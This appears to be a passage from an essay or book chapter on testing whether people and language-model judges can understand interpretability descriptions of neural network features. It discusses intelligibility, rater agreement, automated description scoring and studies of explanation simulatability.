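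This fits Malfatti's view that a speaker can produce understanding in others without having it, as a textbook does. *Speculative Exploration on the Concept of Artificial Agents Conducting Autonomous Research* (2023) similarly calls it unclear whether an AI needs scientific understanding to give it to people, partly because AIs and people may have different belief systems. On this view, the AI only needs to be able to communicate something that people can use.

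The three-person test is more demanding than the second condition, because the referee also questions the teacher. A textbook would fail, since it can't answer questions about a new context. So would a teacher who had memorised a script about the clock network, as soon as the referee asked about a third circle. But the teacher's answers are what show understanding, and the referee could have asked for them without a student. The student mainly provides a standard of comparison, and not always a good one. If the teacher and the student both believe in Llama's month circle, the referee may find their explanations equally fluent. Krenn and colleagues set aside whether the explanations are true, on the grounds that even false theories may provide genuine understanding. Truth can't be set aside for a representation inside a network, because a person who believes in the month circle will be wrong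 about what patching does.

Krenn and colleagues also claim that a machine that truly understands something can explain it and pass it on, even if it is far beyond what experts now know. This goes further than their two conditions, because it makes successful teaching necessary for understanding as well as sufficient. But many good chess players are poor coaches, and under Queloz and Beckmann's idea of opaque understanding, a network could understand a subject in a way that is too complex to communicate. A lesson can fail because of the teacher, the student or the teaching method, so a failed lesson is weak evidence about whether the teacher understands.

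A successful lesson is better evidence about the student, provided that researchers test her beforehand, compare her with people who had a different lesson, and ask her about cases the lesson did not cover. The chess study did all of this except the comparison. To show that the student understands a network's representation, researchers would also have to ask her about cases in which the network has been changed, and check her answers against the network rather than the teacher. The same questions could test the teacher, human or machine, who might score differently from the student.

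## How to check understanding across different people

If a student passes a test on a network's representation and her teacher fails it, the representation is intelligible to the student but not to the teacher. Researchers who report that people can understand a feature are making a wider claim, whose truth depends on which people they mean. *The Who in Explainable AI* (2021) notes that work on explaining AI leaves the question "explainable to whom?" implicit, and argues that the best way to explain a decision depends on the answer.

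### Whose understanding counts

Zhou and Danks (2020), in *Different “Intelligibility” for Different Folks*, argue that intelligibility matters only because it helps people reach their goals. People have different goals for the same system, so no system is intelligible in itself. In one of their examples, a face recognition system identifies a woman. She can at most change the input, for instance by standing in better light, so she needs to know which differences in the input would have changed the result. Someone who runs the system on photographs needs to know what its answers mean and when they are good enough to use. An engineer who wants to improve the system needs to know the causal processes inside it.

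A person can know how a system's inputs affect its outputs without knowing anything about its inner workings. For example, they may know that it always outputs *x*² − *y*² without knowing whether it subtracts one square from the other or multiplies *x* + *y* by *x* − *y*. So calling a representation intelligible is a claim about people with an engineer's goals. Zhou and Danks include in this group anybody who wants to understand the inner workings, whatever their profession. In 2020, they thought that deep networks were almost never intelligible in this sense, given the methods of the time.

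Whether someone can understand something depends on their skill as well as their goal. The trigonometry teacher and the person who has only ever used a clock to tell the time may have the same goal but differ in skill.

Zhou and Danks also accept that false statements can make a system more intelligible. A simple false belief may serve a person's goals better than the truth if it misleads her only in conditions she never encounters. By this standard, the month circle could make Llama intelligible to someone who asks it only ordinary questions about months, but not to a researcher who patches activations.

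In *Scientific Representation and Understanding* (Rice, 2022), the philosopher Collin Rice objects to starting from individuals. He argues that communities of scientists produce understanding over long periods, often with conflicting models. The person who builds a model doesn't decide what it represents, because other scientists read it according to shared conventions. In the kinetic theory of gases, for example, physicists take for granted that averages over all the molecules matter and that their individual positions do not. Someone who didn't know this might think a drawing of a few molecules in a box shows where they are.

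Descriptions of features depend on conventions too. An interpretability researcher knows that the label "coffee" is shorthand for what some texts that strongly activate the feature had in common, but a newcomer may take it as a definition. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) likewise holds that no single individual has scientific understanding, and that understanding lasts only if people pass it on.

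If Rice is right, it makes sense to test groups as well as individuals. One person may know where the clock network places the hours and another how it scores them, so they can say what deleting a circle would do only if they work together. But testing the pair doesn't measure what either could do alone, which matters in a hospital where a doctor on night duty has nobody to ask.

### What a claim of intelligibility should name

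The claim that a representation is intelligible is therefore incomplete unless the researcher says who the people were, what training they had, which description they used, how much time they had and what kind of question they answered. A complete claim about the clock network might be that, after an hour's lesson on the two dials, 17 of 20 mathematics teachers could say what deleting or reweighting a circle would do, with a pencil and five minutes per question.

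This claim sounds much less impressive than "people can understand the network", but other researchers can check it and change one detail at a time. If teachers fail when they have only ten seconds per question, they may still understand the representation on the manipulation account, but we have no evidence that they understand it on the anticipation account. If nurses fail after the same lesson, they may need a longer lesson or a different description.

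### The illusion of explanatory depth

The quickest way to find out whether people understand a system is to ask them. Zhou and Danks point out that researchers often measure intelligibility this way, although the answers show only whether the system seems intelligible to the people asked.

The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed in 2002 how misleading such answers can be. Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, describes their procedure:

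1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale and rated how well they knew how various devices and systems worked.
2. They explained in detail how these worked, then rated their original knowledge again.
3. They answered questions that experts consider central to understanding each device, and gave another rating.
4. They read a short but thorough explanation by an expert, and rated their original knowledge once more.

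The ratings fell sharply from one step to the next, and many participants were shocked by how little they knew. People judged their knowledge of facts, procedures and stories quite accurately, so the drop reflected more than general overconfidence. This effect is called the illusion of explanatory depth.

Rozenblit and Keil suggested several reasons why people overestimate how well they understand things. People may mistake what they can see in an object for what they know about it. Someone who knows what a car's brakes do may assume they also know how the brake lines and pads work. People also seldom have to explain things, so they rarely find out that they can't, and they don't know in advance what a full explanation would look like.

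A researcher reading texts that activate a feature is in a similar position. The pattern may seem obvious while she can see the texts, and naming it may make her feel she knows what the feature does later in the network. It makes sense to take the texts away before testing her.

Ylikoski hypothesizes that scientists are prone to the same illusion, though he says he found little research on the question. Scientists think with the same minds as everybody else, and journals give them detailed rules for presenting data and methods but none for presenting explanations. Scientists also lack the expert's explanation that showed Rozenblit and Keil's participants what they had missed. Interpretability researchers have no correct explanation of a large network to compare theirs with either, but they are better off because they can check almost any prediction by running the network.

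Some of the other sources of illusion that Ylikoski lists also apply to interpretability. Familiar things don't puzzle people, so a researcher may never ask how a feature with a familiar name works. Circular explanations are hard to spot. For example, someone may say that a feature responds to a text because it is a bridge feature, when all she means by "bridge feature" is a feature that responds to such texts. And a person who has worked hard to master a theory may think she understands the phenomenon when she only understands the theory. For example, someone who reasons fluently with the month circle may think that she understands Llama.

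### Confidence and AI explanations

Explanations of AI systems can create a similar false confidence. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people were as satisfied with placebic explanations, which tell the reader nothing useful, as with explanations they could act on. In another study it cites, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's wrong recommendations and did not improve how well people and AI performed together.

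Lukassen and colleagues used language models in place of human readers, so their experiments are not direct evidence about how people feel, but the design is worth copying. A program forecast a household's weekly electricity use. For each forecast, the language models chose which of four ranges the size of the error fell in and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

| What the judges saw | Correct | Average confidence |
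|---|---|---|
| The forecast and the data it was based on | 36% | 3.33 |
| The same, plus figures on what influenced the forecast and how accurate the program usually is | 42% | 3.81 |
| The same, plus a written explanation | 39% | 3.92 |

The written explanation did not reliably change accuracy or confidence in this experiment, so most of the rise in confidence came from the figures. In a separate experiment with placebic texts, Lukassen and colleagues found that including a text raised confidence, whatever it said. Explanations did not improve accuracy in any of the five tasks, and in one they seem to have made the judges worse at noticing unreliable forecasts.

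The judges were also not very good at the task. Of the 60 forecasts, 29 had errors in the second-smallest range, so a judge who always chose that range would have been right 48% of the time. The judges' confidence ratings were above the middle of the scale throughout, so nobody could have detected the weak performance from them.

### Agreement and accuracy

Researchers may also check whether people agree with one another. Suppose two raters read a description of a feature and judge whether each of 100 texts activates it. Half the texts activate the feature, and each rater says "yes" to 50. They give the same answer for 80 texts.

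Some of this agreement is due to chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for it:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>)/(1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>),

where *p*<sub>o</sub> is the proportion of answers on which the raters agree and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the proportion we would expect by chance. Two people who each say "yes" to half the texts at random will agree on half of them, so κ is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.6. Researchers often regard this as respectable. Yet the answers could look like this:

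| | Texts that activate the feature | Texts that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters say yes | 25 | 15 |
| Both raters say no | 15 | 25 |
| The raters disagree | 10 | 10 |

Only 50 of the 80 shared answers are right. On the 20 texts where the raters disagree, exactly one of them must be right. If each rater is right on 10 of these, both score 60 out of 100. Guessing would give about 50.

If two raters were each right 60% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on only about 52 texts, since 0.6² + 0.4² is 0.52. Agreement on 80 means they are making the same mistakes, probably because the description misleads them both. If the description is "coffee", both may say "yes" to every text about espresso and "no" to every text about coffins, whatever the feature does.

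For yes-or-no questions, the raters' average accuracy is

*r* + (1 − *a*)/2,

where *a* is the proportion of texts on which they agree and *r* is the proportion on which both are right. If they agree on 80%, their average accuracy could be anything from 10% to 90%. Low agreement therefore rules out high accuracy for both, but high agreement doesn't guarantee it. Agreement is still worth measuring, because it shows whether people take a description in the same way. To find out whether they have understood the network, researchers have to compare their answers with what the network does.

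### Questions of different depth

A test can also grade people instead of only passing or failing them. Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*, propose such a test based on the work of de Regt, who is a co-author. They note that we usually judge whether a person understands something by what she can do in an exam, rather than by inspecting what goes on inside her, and they would judge machines the same way. Like Kuorikoski and Ylikoski, they don't count the feeling of understanding as evidence.

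On their proposal, how well someone understands a phenomenon depends on how complete a representation of it she has, whether she can explain it consistently and in line with the evidence, and how broad a range of relevant what-if inferences she gets right. They measure these with what-questions, why-questions and w-questions, their name for what-if questions. For the clock network, we could ask:

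- How many circles does the network use?
- Why do wrong answers two hours off score higher than those one hour off?
- What would happen to the scores without the 150-degree circle?

The why-question compares two things on purpose. Ylikoski recommends stating what needs explaining as a contrast, because people are often vague about it. A question without a contrast, such as "Why does the network score hours as it does?", could have many good answers.

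A reviewer told Barman and colleagues that being able to answer w-questions is already enough for understanding. They reply that a test with only w-questions would lose information. A learner might be able to explain why the 150-degree circle lowers the neighbours' scores but not yet work out what a swap does. She understands something, but the test would give her the same score as someone who knows nothing about the network.

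They also think that anyone who can answer w-questions should be able to answer why-questions, which seems doubtful. Someone who has spent a week switching off parts of the clock network may correctly predict what the next edit will do without being able to explain why. Ylikoski calls such understanding tacit, and says that science also requires people to state the underlying principles. Reporting the three scores separately is therefore safer than treating them as successive levels of understanding.

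The proposal also leaves part of the anticipation account untested. Barman and colleagues quote de Regt's criterion but restate it in terms of what-if inferences, without the ban on exact calculation. A person with a pencil and plenty of time could get full marks by calculating the answers, so a test of anticipation needs rules that prevent this.

### A what-if test and an anticipation test

To check both abilities, researchers could assign people at random to three groups. One group gets the true description of the clock network. A second gets none. The third gets a false description that is just as short and clear, for example that the network adds hours on an ordinary clock dial and that nothing later in the network uses the second dial. Everybody then answers questions like these:

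| | What-if test | Anticipation test |
|---|---|---|
| Sample question | What is 9 plus 5 if hour 9 moves to hour 10's position on the 150-degree circle and that circle keeps only a tenth of its weight? | Which wrong hours come closest to winning if a 120-degree dial replaces the 150-degree one? |
| Right answer | 3 | The hours three off |
| Answer that follows from the false description | 2 | The neighbouring hours |
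| Aids | A pencil, the description and drawings, but not the network | None |
| Time | Several minutes | Ten seconds |

The group without a description shows how many questions people can answer from general knowledge or luck, which can be many. In the earlier table, four of the five changes to the clock network left the answer to 9 plus 5 at 2, so a person who knew only ordinary clock arithmetic and assumed that no change mattered would get four out of five right. The AlphaZero study had no comparison group.

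The group with the false description shows whether people are reasoning from what they were told. On questions where the two descriptions imply different answers, this group should do worse than the group with no description. If it does as well as the group with the true description, either the questions don't distinguish between the two descriptions or the participants are ignoring what they were given. A fourth group would be useful for also measuring confidence. It would get a placebic description, which sounds explanatory but gives no useful information, such as a paragraph saying that the network has learned rich representations of time.

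The test should include kinds of change the lesson did not cover, such as replacement dials. Someone who has only memorised that the closest hours are two off will get the sample anticipation question wrong.

Researchers should also fix the questions, the scoring and the pass mark before anybody takes the test. Otherwise they may be tempted to keep the questions on which the description did well. The best way to avoid this is to define a large set of possible changes to the network, draw some at random and run the edited network to get the right answers. The pass mark matters because some people will guess well by luck. If the pass mark is 15 out of 20 yes-or-no questions, about 2% of people who guess every answer would pass.

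Taking away the pencil may not prevent calculation in the anticipation test, since some people are quick at mental arithmetic. Psychologists sometimes give people a second task, such as repeating a string of digits, to keep them from working things out. Researchers could also include a few questions that nobody should be able to answer without calculating, such as the weight at which the clock network's closest wrong hours change. If participants get these right in ten seconds, they are calculating anyway or have seen the answers.

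Finally, people who pass the test could teach a second group without help from the researchers. The second group would take the same kind of test with new questions, so that their teachers couldn't just give them the answers. If the second group does well, the description works without the researchers' hints and corrections, and a community can preserve the understanding by teaching it. If the second group does badly, the first group's understanding may be tacit, or its members may just be poor teachers. Asking the first group to write down their explanations would help to tell which.

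Researchers should report how many people in each group passed, as well as the average score. An average of 70% could mean that everybody got 70%, or that half the people got 90% and the other half 50%. In the second case, the representation may be intelligible only to some people, and it would be worth finding out how they differ from the rest.

### Five medical experts

In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) ran something like the simplest part of such a test with doctors. They studied a search system that finds medical texts relevant to a question by turning each text into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. They trained a sparse autoencoder on these lists, and a language model described each feature after seeing texts and questions that strongly activated it. For example, the language model described one feature as reacting to texts about bone tissue, regeneration,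 remodelling and cells.

Five medical experts then judged whether a given feature would be active on a given passage. There were 30 features and 30 passages, 15 of which activated the feature in question. The experts rated each passage from 1 ("definitely not") to 4 ("definitely yes"), and the researchers averaged the five ratings. The averages gave the right answer for 27 of the 30 passages. Someone who guessed would do this well less than once in 200,000 tries, so the descriptions clearly gave the experts some useful information.

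But the average doesn't show how well each expert did. If each expert was right 75% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, a majority of the five would be right about 90% of the time. The majority would be just as accurate if all five gave the same answers and each was right 90% of the time. Averaging also gives confident experts more weight than hesitant ones. If the cut-off was the middle of the scale, two experts who answered 4 would outweigh three who answered 2, because the average is 2.8. So the result shows what five doctors can do together. That may be what matters on Rice's view, but a doctor interpreting a feature alone would want to know the individual scores.

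The choice of features also limits what the result shows. Bouchacourt and Brison drew the 30 features at random from the 60 whose descriptions had scored highest with a model judge. The judge scored 2,379 features in their main autoencoder. If the 60 came from this autoencoder, they were the top 2.5%, and the study doesn't show how the experts would have done on the other 97.5%. The experts' averaged answers correlated at 0.81 with the actual activations, while the model judge's answers correlated at 0.44 on average across all the scored features. This doesn't show that the experts were better than the model, since they had much easier features and their answers were pooled.

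The passages may have been easy too. The experts' task followed an automatic version in which a feature counted as active on a text only if it was among the 20 strongest there, and as inactive only if it was completely off. Up to 64 features could be active on a text, so this rule left out the weaker activations, which the model judge predicted less accurately. Most of medicine also has nothing to do with bones, so a randomly chosen passage that doesn't activate the bone feature will usually be easy to reject.

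One of Bouchacourt and Brison's examples would make a harder question. A passage recommends testing a patient's blood lipids and liver function every three months. Most doctors would call this laboratory monitoring, but the passage doesn't use the word "laboratory", and the feature labelled "laboratory" was completely inactive. An expert who understood the label perfectly would probably have wrongly expected the feature to be active. All three of the experts' mistakes in the test itself were the opposite, as they expected a feature to be inactive when it was active. This suggests that some descriptions were too narrow, though three cases are weak evidence.

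About one passage per feature is too few to show which of the 30 features the experts understood. The total is also uncertain, since a score of 27 out of 30 has a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 97%. Bouchacourt and Brison report no group that was given false descriptions and no group without medical training. If people without medical training had done as well, either the descriptions would be intelligible to a much wider audience or the task might require little more than matching words.

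Agreement among judges would not have settled these questions. When Bouchacourt and Brison gave the descriptions to three language models, the correlation between two models' answers ranged from 0.49 to 0.83, depending on the pair and the collection of texts. But the main model's answers had a correlation of only 0.23 to 0.44 with the actual activations.

The experts also had to say only what activates a feature. They did not have to predict how the search results would change if a researcher switched the "laboratory" feature off, or which kinds of question the system would tend to answer badly. The second prediction would suit an anticipation test. In another of Bouchacourt and Brison's examples, the system ranked a passage about acne patients above one that answered a question about newborn babies, because several features for topics such as retinoids and laboratory work outweighed the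 one for infant health. A doctor who understood how the features combine might have foreseen this kind of mistake.

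## Whether a language model can stand in for the human

Five doctors could judge 30 features, but a large autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million units. A person who spent five minutes on each and worked 2,000 hours a year would need about 1,400 years. Even ordinary research autoencoders often have tens of thousands of features, and Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, call it infeasible to describe that many by hand. Most researchers therefore have a language model write the descriptions and a model judge, which may be the same model, take the test of understanding in place of a person.

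### Writing a description and scoring it

Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in 2023, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. It has four steps:

1. Researchers run many texts through the network and collect examples that activate the feature.
2. A language model reads these examples and writes a short description of what they have in common.
3. A judge reads the description and predicts how strongly the feature will activate on each word of some new texts.
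4. The researchers compare the predictions with the real activations. The better they match, the higher the description's score.

Bills and colleagues based the score on the correlation between predicted and real activations. Collecting a prediction for every word takes a lot of compute, so Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues proposed two tasks in 2024 that need less. In the detection task, the judge only has to predict which texts activate the feature. In the fuzzing task, the researchers mark some words in each text, and the judge predicts whether the marked words activate the feature.

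The three tasks can give different results for the same description. Suppose a feature has an activation of 8 on "coffee" and 6 on "coffin" in the sentence "She drank coffee beside the coffin", and 0 on the other words. A judge predicts 10 for every word that fits the description and 0 for the rest.

| Task | Description: "coffee" | Description: "words beginning with *coff*" |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting every activation | Correlation of 0.76 | Correlation of 0.99 |
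| Detection: does the sentence activate the feature? | Yes (right) | Yes (right) |
| Fuzzing, with "coffin" marked: does the marked word activate it? | No (wrong) | Yes (right) |

Detection would reveal the problem with "coffee" only if one of the texts mentioned coffins but not coffee. Heap and colleagues mostly used fuzzing, because earlier work had found that fuzzing scores correlate with those of the original method.

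All three tasks are about what activates a feature, which may be a poor guide to what steering it does. Researchers can instead score a description by intervention, for example by steering several features, showing the judge the resulting texts, and asking which text goes with which description. But a judge could match "Golden Gate Bridge" to a text about the bridge without foreseeing the steering's other effects. Asking the judge to predict the changes before seeing the text would be a better what-if test.

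### Scores from untrained networks

Heap and colleagues tested whether features are hard to describe when they come from a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread. They then trained autoencoders on the activations and had Llama-3.1-70B write and score descriptions of 100 features from each autoencoder.

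For the largest model, the random versions scored about as well as the trained one. As a control, the researchers fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, so no word had the same representation twice. The scores then fell almost to chance.

The control suggests why the random networks did so well. A random network still treats the word "coffee" in much the same way whenever it occurs, so an autoencoder can find a feature that responds to that word. Such a feature is very easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured how far each feature's activation was spread over different words, using the entropy

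H = −Σ *p*<sub>*i*</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>*i*</sub>,

where *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on word *i*. A feature that responds to one word has an entropy of 0, while one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the features there are more abstract. In the random networks it tended to stay low, a difference that the scores did not show.

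Earlier researchers had found that scores did distinguish trained one-layer networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues also found lower scores for random versions of their smallest models, so the problem seems to get worse as models get larger. They suggest that the autoencoder may be faithfully describing the simple computation a random network still performs on its input, and they do not conclude that autoencoders find nothing real.

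I think this is a good defence of the judge. If a feature responds only to "coffee", then "coffee" is a true description, and a person would probably use it as successfully as the judge did. But the score isn't evidence that the network learned the feature or uses it for anything.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) found a similar problem with a trained network. They left the network, Gemma-2-2B, unchanged but restricted what the autoencoder could learn, for instance by fixing its directions at random values. Descriptions of the restricted autoencoders' features scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for those of ordinary autoencoders. On a test of targeted edits to the model, the restricted autoencoders scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72, so a test by intervention would not necessarily have told them apart.

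These autoencoders were still partly trained, however. In one version, the directions were fixed, but the autoencoder could learn when to activate each feature. In another, each direction could turn up to 37 degrees from its random starting point. That is a large turn in a space with more than 2,000 dimensions, where two random directions are almost always nearly at right angles. A direction that starts at right angles to a meaningful one and turns 37 degrees towards it reaches a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it.

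Korznikov and colleagues also tested four autoencoder designs on activations they had built from 3,200 known features. Three of the designs recovered only 7 to 9% of these features, although they reproduced the activations fairly well. The fourth recovered 43%.

A feature can also depend on the particular training run that produced it. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on GPT-2 from several random starting points. On average, 47 of the 50 features that mattered most to the model's predictions had no close match in another run. The cause was a single direction that accounted for nearly all the variation in the activations, and removing it before training solved most of the problem. Some other models, such as Gemma-2-9B, did not have the problem. A judge who is given one description of one feature cannot tell whether that feature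 would appear in another run.

### Testing explanations of behaviour

Other researchers use model judges to test a language model's explanations of its own answers. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) call an explanation counterfactually simulatable if it lets people correctly infer the model's answers to related questions. For example, if a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, people will expect it to say that penguins can fly too.

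In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people there do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to answer that pork belly is also hard to find there, but GPT-4 answered the opposite. The explanation was reasonable and factually correct, but it misled people about how GPT-4 would answer a related question.

Chen and colleagues use two measures. A language model first writes follow-up questions, and people set aside those to which the explanation implies no answer. For the questions that remain,

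precision = the share on which the implied answer matches the model's real answer,

generality = 1 − the average similarity between two questions.

One way to measure the similarity of two questions is to divide the number of words they share by the total number of different words across the two, ignoring words like "is" and "to". "Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca?" and "Is it hard to find pepperoni in Casablanca?" share three of six words, so their similarity is 0.5. An explanation that also had implications for questions about penguins and planets would be more general.

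Explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80% on yes-or-no questions. To check that bad explanations would score lower, the researchers also forced a model to justify the answer it had rejected. These explanations had a precision of 38%, compared with 83% for ordinary ones. Precision was unrelated to how plausible people found an explanation, so asking people which explanations they like would not have identified the precise ones.

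These tests evaluate explanations of behaviour, not descriptions of representations. Someone can correctly predict GPT-4's answer about pork belly without knowing anything about its activations. If Llama explained its answers to ordinary month questions by describing a month circle, the explanation could have perfect precision even though Llama adds in base ten.

### People and judges on the same questions

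Chen and colleagues wanted to replace people with model judges because several people had to answer every follow-up question. They compared the two using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance. On general-knowledge questions, kappa was 0.50 between two people and 0.49 between a person and GPT-4, but only 0.34 between a person and GPT-3. On a second task, predicting which of two replies a model would prefer, kappa was 0.27 between people and 0.30 between a person and GPT-4.

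GPT-4 therefore agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. On the second task this means little, because people hardly agreed at all. Chen and colleagues had also narrowed the task to reduce disagreement, by screening participants with an exam and telling them to decide whether the explanation logically implied an answer. This makes people more consistent, but it also makes the task more like the logic exercises that language models often do well.

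Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave people a freer task. Their 28 volunteers, all university students, saw a question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and guessed how GPT-4 would answer the follow-up. They then did the same when also shown GPT-4's explanation. Two model judges, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1, also predicted answers with and without explanations.

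People's accuracy rose from 61% to 63% with the explanations, or about 14 more correct guesses in 700. That gain could be due to chance, or to practice, since the explanations came second. People's confidence rose much more, from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. The judges seemed to benefit far more than people, with accuracy rising by about 15 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 30 for GPT-3.5, averaged over explanations from three models.

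But the judges could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, whereas people always had to answer. The difference is large for one set of follow-up questions:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy | 56% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5's accuracy | 36% | 66% |
| Questions GPT-3.5 chose to answer | 44% | 77% |
| GPT-3.5's accuracy on those it answered | 81% | 85% |

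Most of the judge's improvement came from answering more questions. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined to answer, its accuracy would have risen from about 64% to 77%. That is still a bigger gain than people's, but people answered only a sample of the questions and saw two kinds of explanation, while this judge saw only step-by-step ones.

On the questions that people answered, the judge made the same guess as a person about 60% of the time, with or without explanations. If both said "yes" to half the questions, kappa would be only about 0.2. Agreement between people and judges evidently depends heavily on the task, so we can't assume the figure from Chen and colleagues holds for judges in general.

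People's notes on their guesses help show when explanations worked. People guessed well when an explanation stated a rule they could apply to the follow-up question, and worse when it contained a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. A test that uses only model judges would not show which details mislead people.

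### What the judge already knows

A judge may predict well because it already knows the subject, in which case its score is weak evidence about the explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the judge's accuracy with and without the explanation. It measures the gain as a share of the possible improvement, as Hake did for physics classes, so a judge that goes from 80% to 85% has a gain of 25%.

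Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, many about medical or business data. In a typical pair, a model said whether a patient had heart disease and explained why. Five model judges then predicted its answer for a patient who differed in one or two respects. The explanations produced gains of 11 to 37%, or 4 to 11 percentage points, in the judges' predictions.

This is good evidence that the explanations contain information useful to a judge, but much of that information may not be specific to the model. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. Averaged over each family of models, these borrowed explanations produced 88 to 95% of the gain. Similarly, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* reports that reading Llama's step-by-step reasoning improved a judge's exact predictions of Llama's answers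 by 24 percentage points, but also improved its predictions of other models' answers by 18. In both studies, a model's own explanation helped more than a borrowed one, so it seems to carry some information specific to that model.

For 6 to 15% of the pairs, depending on the model, all five judges were wrong after reading the explanation. GPT-5.2, for example, had to choose between letting a car drive on into four men and swerving into four women. It chose to let the car drive on, and its explanation was that it preferred not to take active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve. A person would very likely have been misled too, but Mayne and colleagues' main experiments had no human participants.

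A judge's predictions can also depend little on the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan et al., 2026) studied judges that predict how a smaller model will classify texts, such as biographies by profession. The smaller model had misclassified half of the test texts, so a judge that always gave the correct class would score 50%. Yet on several datasets, judges scored over 70% when given only the task and the names of the classes. To do so, they must have matched at least 40% of the smaller model's mistakes without having seen any of its predictions.

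Adding explanations changed the judges' predictions only a little. In one example, one method's explanation of the class "dentist" listed teeth and dentistry, while another's listed scholarship and professors as evidence against the class. The first seems much more helpful, but both methods averaged 71%. Poché and colleagues suspect that the judges mostly solved the classification task themselves, though they note that this does not prove the judges made no use of the explanations.

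One remedy is to hide the class names, so that the judge has to choose between "Class 0" and "Class 1". Poché and colleagues showed that this creates another shortcut. They wrote explanations that only matched each code to its real class, such as "surgeon" for Class 0. These contained no information about how the smaller model worked, but they scored higher than every real method of the same type.

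Poché and colleagues used judges that had at most 15 billion weights and did not reason step by step, so larger ones may make better use of explanations. Explanations helped more when the task was hard, such as telling anger from annoyance. They recommend using unfamiliar or difficult tasks, including more of the smaller model's mistakes, and comparing real explanations with ones that only leak the answer.

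The description of a single feature is harder to bypass in this way. A judge can't work out from general knowledge whether a randomly chosen feature responds to bridges or bone tissue, so without the description it should do little better than chance. A control with no description, or with another feature's description, is still worth running, because the texts that activate features may be unusual in ways a judge can spot.

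### What a good score can establish

Model judges can assess many more features than people can, and this scale also makes better experiments possible. A judge can take the same test with the true description, a false one and none at all, because researchers can stop it from remembering its earlier answers. People remember theirs, so each person can fairly take only one version. A judge also applies the same standard to the first feature and the fifty-thousandth, whereas a person would get bored well before then.

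This consistency does not hold across judges. In Poché and colleagues' experiments, explanations slightly helped three judges, while a fourth tended to do worse with them. The three agreed on about 85% of their predictions, but they may all have used the same shortcut.

The main objection is that a good score shows only that some system can use the description. Chen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model's own weights, which are a perfectly faithful explanation of the model because running them gives every answer, but which people can hardly use. A description in English may also score well without helping people, because language models can respond to words in ways that people do not expect, as they did to the machine-only synonyms in Hewitt and colleagues' experiments. The risk is greater when the same model writes and judges the descriptions, or when researchers train a model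 on the descriptions that judges scored highest. Both practices favour descriptions that suit language models, whether or not they suit people.

A language model judge can also give a score that is too low. The picture of two dials makes the clock network much easier for a person to understand, but a judge that takes only text can't process it. A few words that remind a doctor of a familiar condition might also mean more to her than to a judge.

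Researchers could find out how much this matters by testing people on a sample. Suppose a judge passes the descriptions of 60,000 features and fails those of 40,000, and researchers test people on 100 features drawn at random from each group. If people pass 80 of the first hundred and 10 of the second, we can estimate that about 52,000 of the features are intelligible to people like them: 48,000 that the judge passed and 4,000 that it failed. The sample would also show which kinds of description suit the judge but not people. Researchers would have to repeat the comparison whenever they changed the judge, the test or the group of people.

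### Judges that calculate

Under the manipulation account, people may use a pencil and take their time, so calculating doesn't rule out a language model as a judge. If the judge correctly predicts the result of a new swap when given a description of the clock network, the description contains enough information to work out that result. The judge, like a person, must not be able to run the edited network.

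Researchers can also ask the judge to write out its steps, then give those steps to a person. It doesn't matter much whether the judge reached its answer that way, as long as the steps follow from the description and the person can understand them. If she can then solve a different swap alone, the judge has helped show that the representation is intelligible to her. If the steps run to 50 pages and she gets lost, the judge's success is weak evidence of what she can understand.

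Replacing the human with a language model is a bigger problem for the anticipation account. Its test bans exact calculation, and nobody knows how to stop a language model from calculating. Forbidding it to write out its reasoning is not enough, since Feucht and colleagues found that Llama adds numbers in its middle layers before it produces a word of its answer. A time limit doesn't help either, because a computer can do an enormous amount of arithmetic in ten seconds.

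Suppose a language model acting as judge reads the formula for the clock network and correctly says that the hours three away from the right answer come closest to winning when a 120-degree dial replaces the 150-degree one. The model may have calculated all twelve scores, which a person could not do in the time allowed. Adding a few questions that require exact calculation, as in the test for people, would not show whether the model had calculated its answer, because a model that gets those questions wrong may still have done easier calculations on the others.

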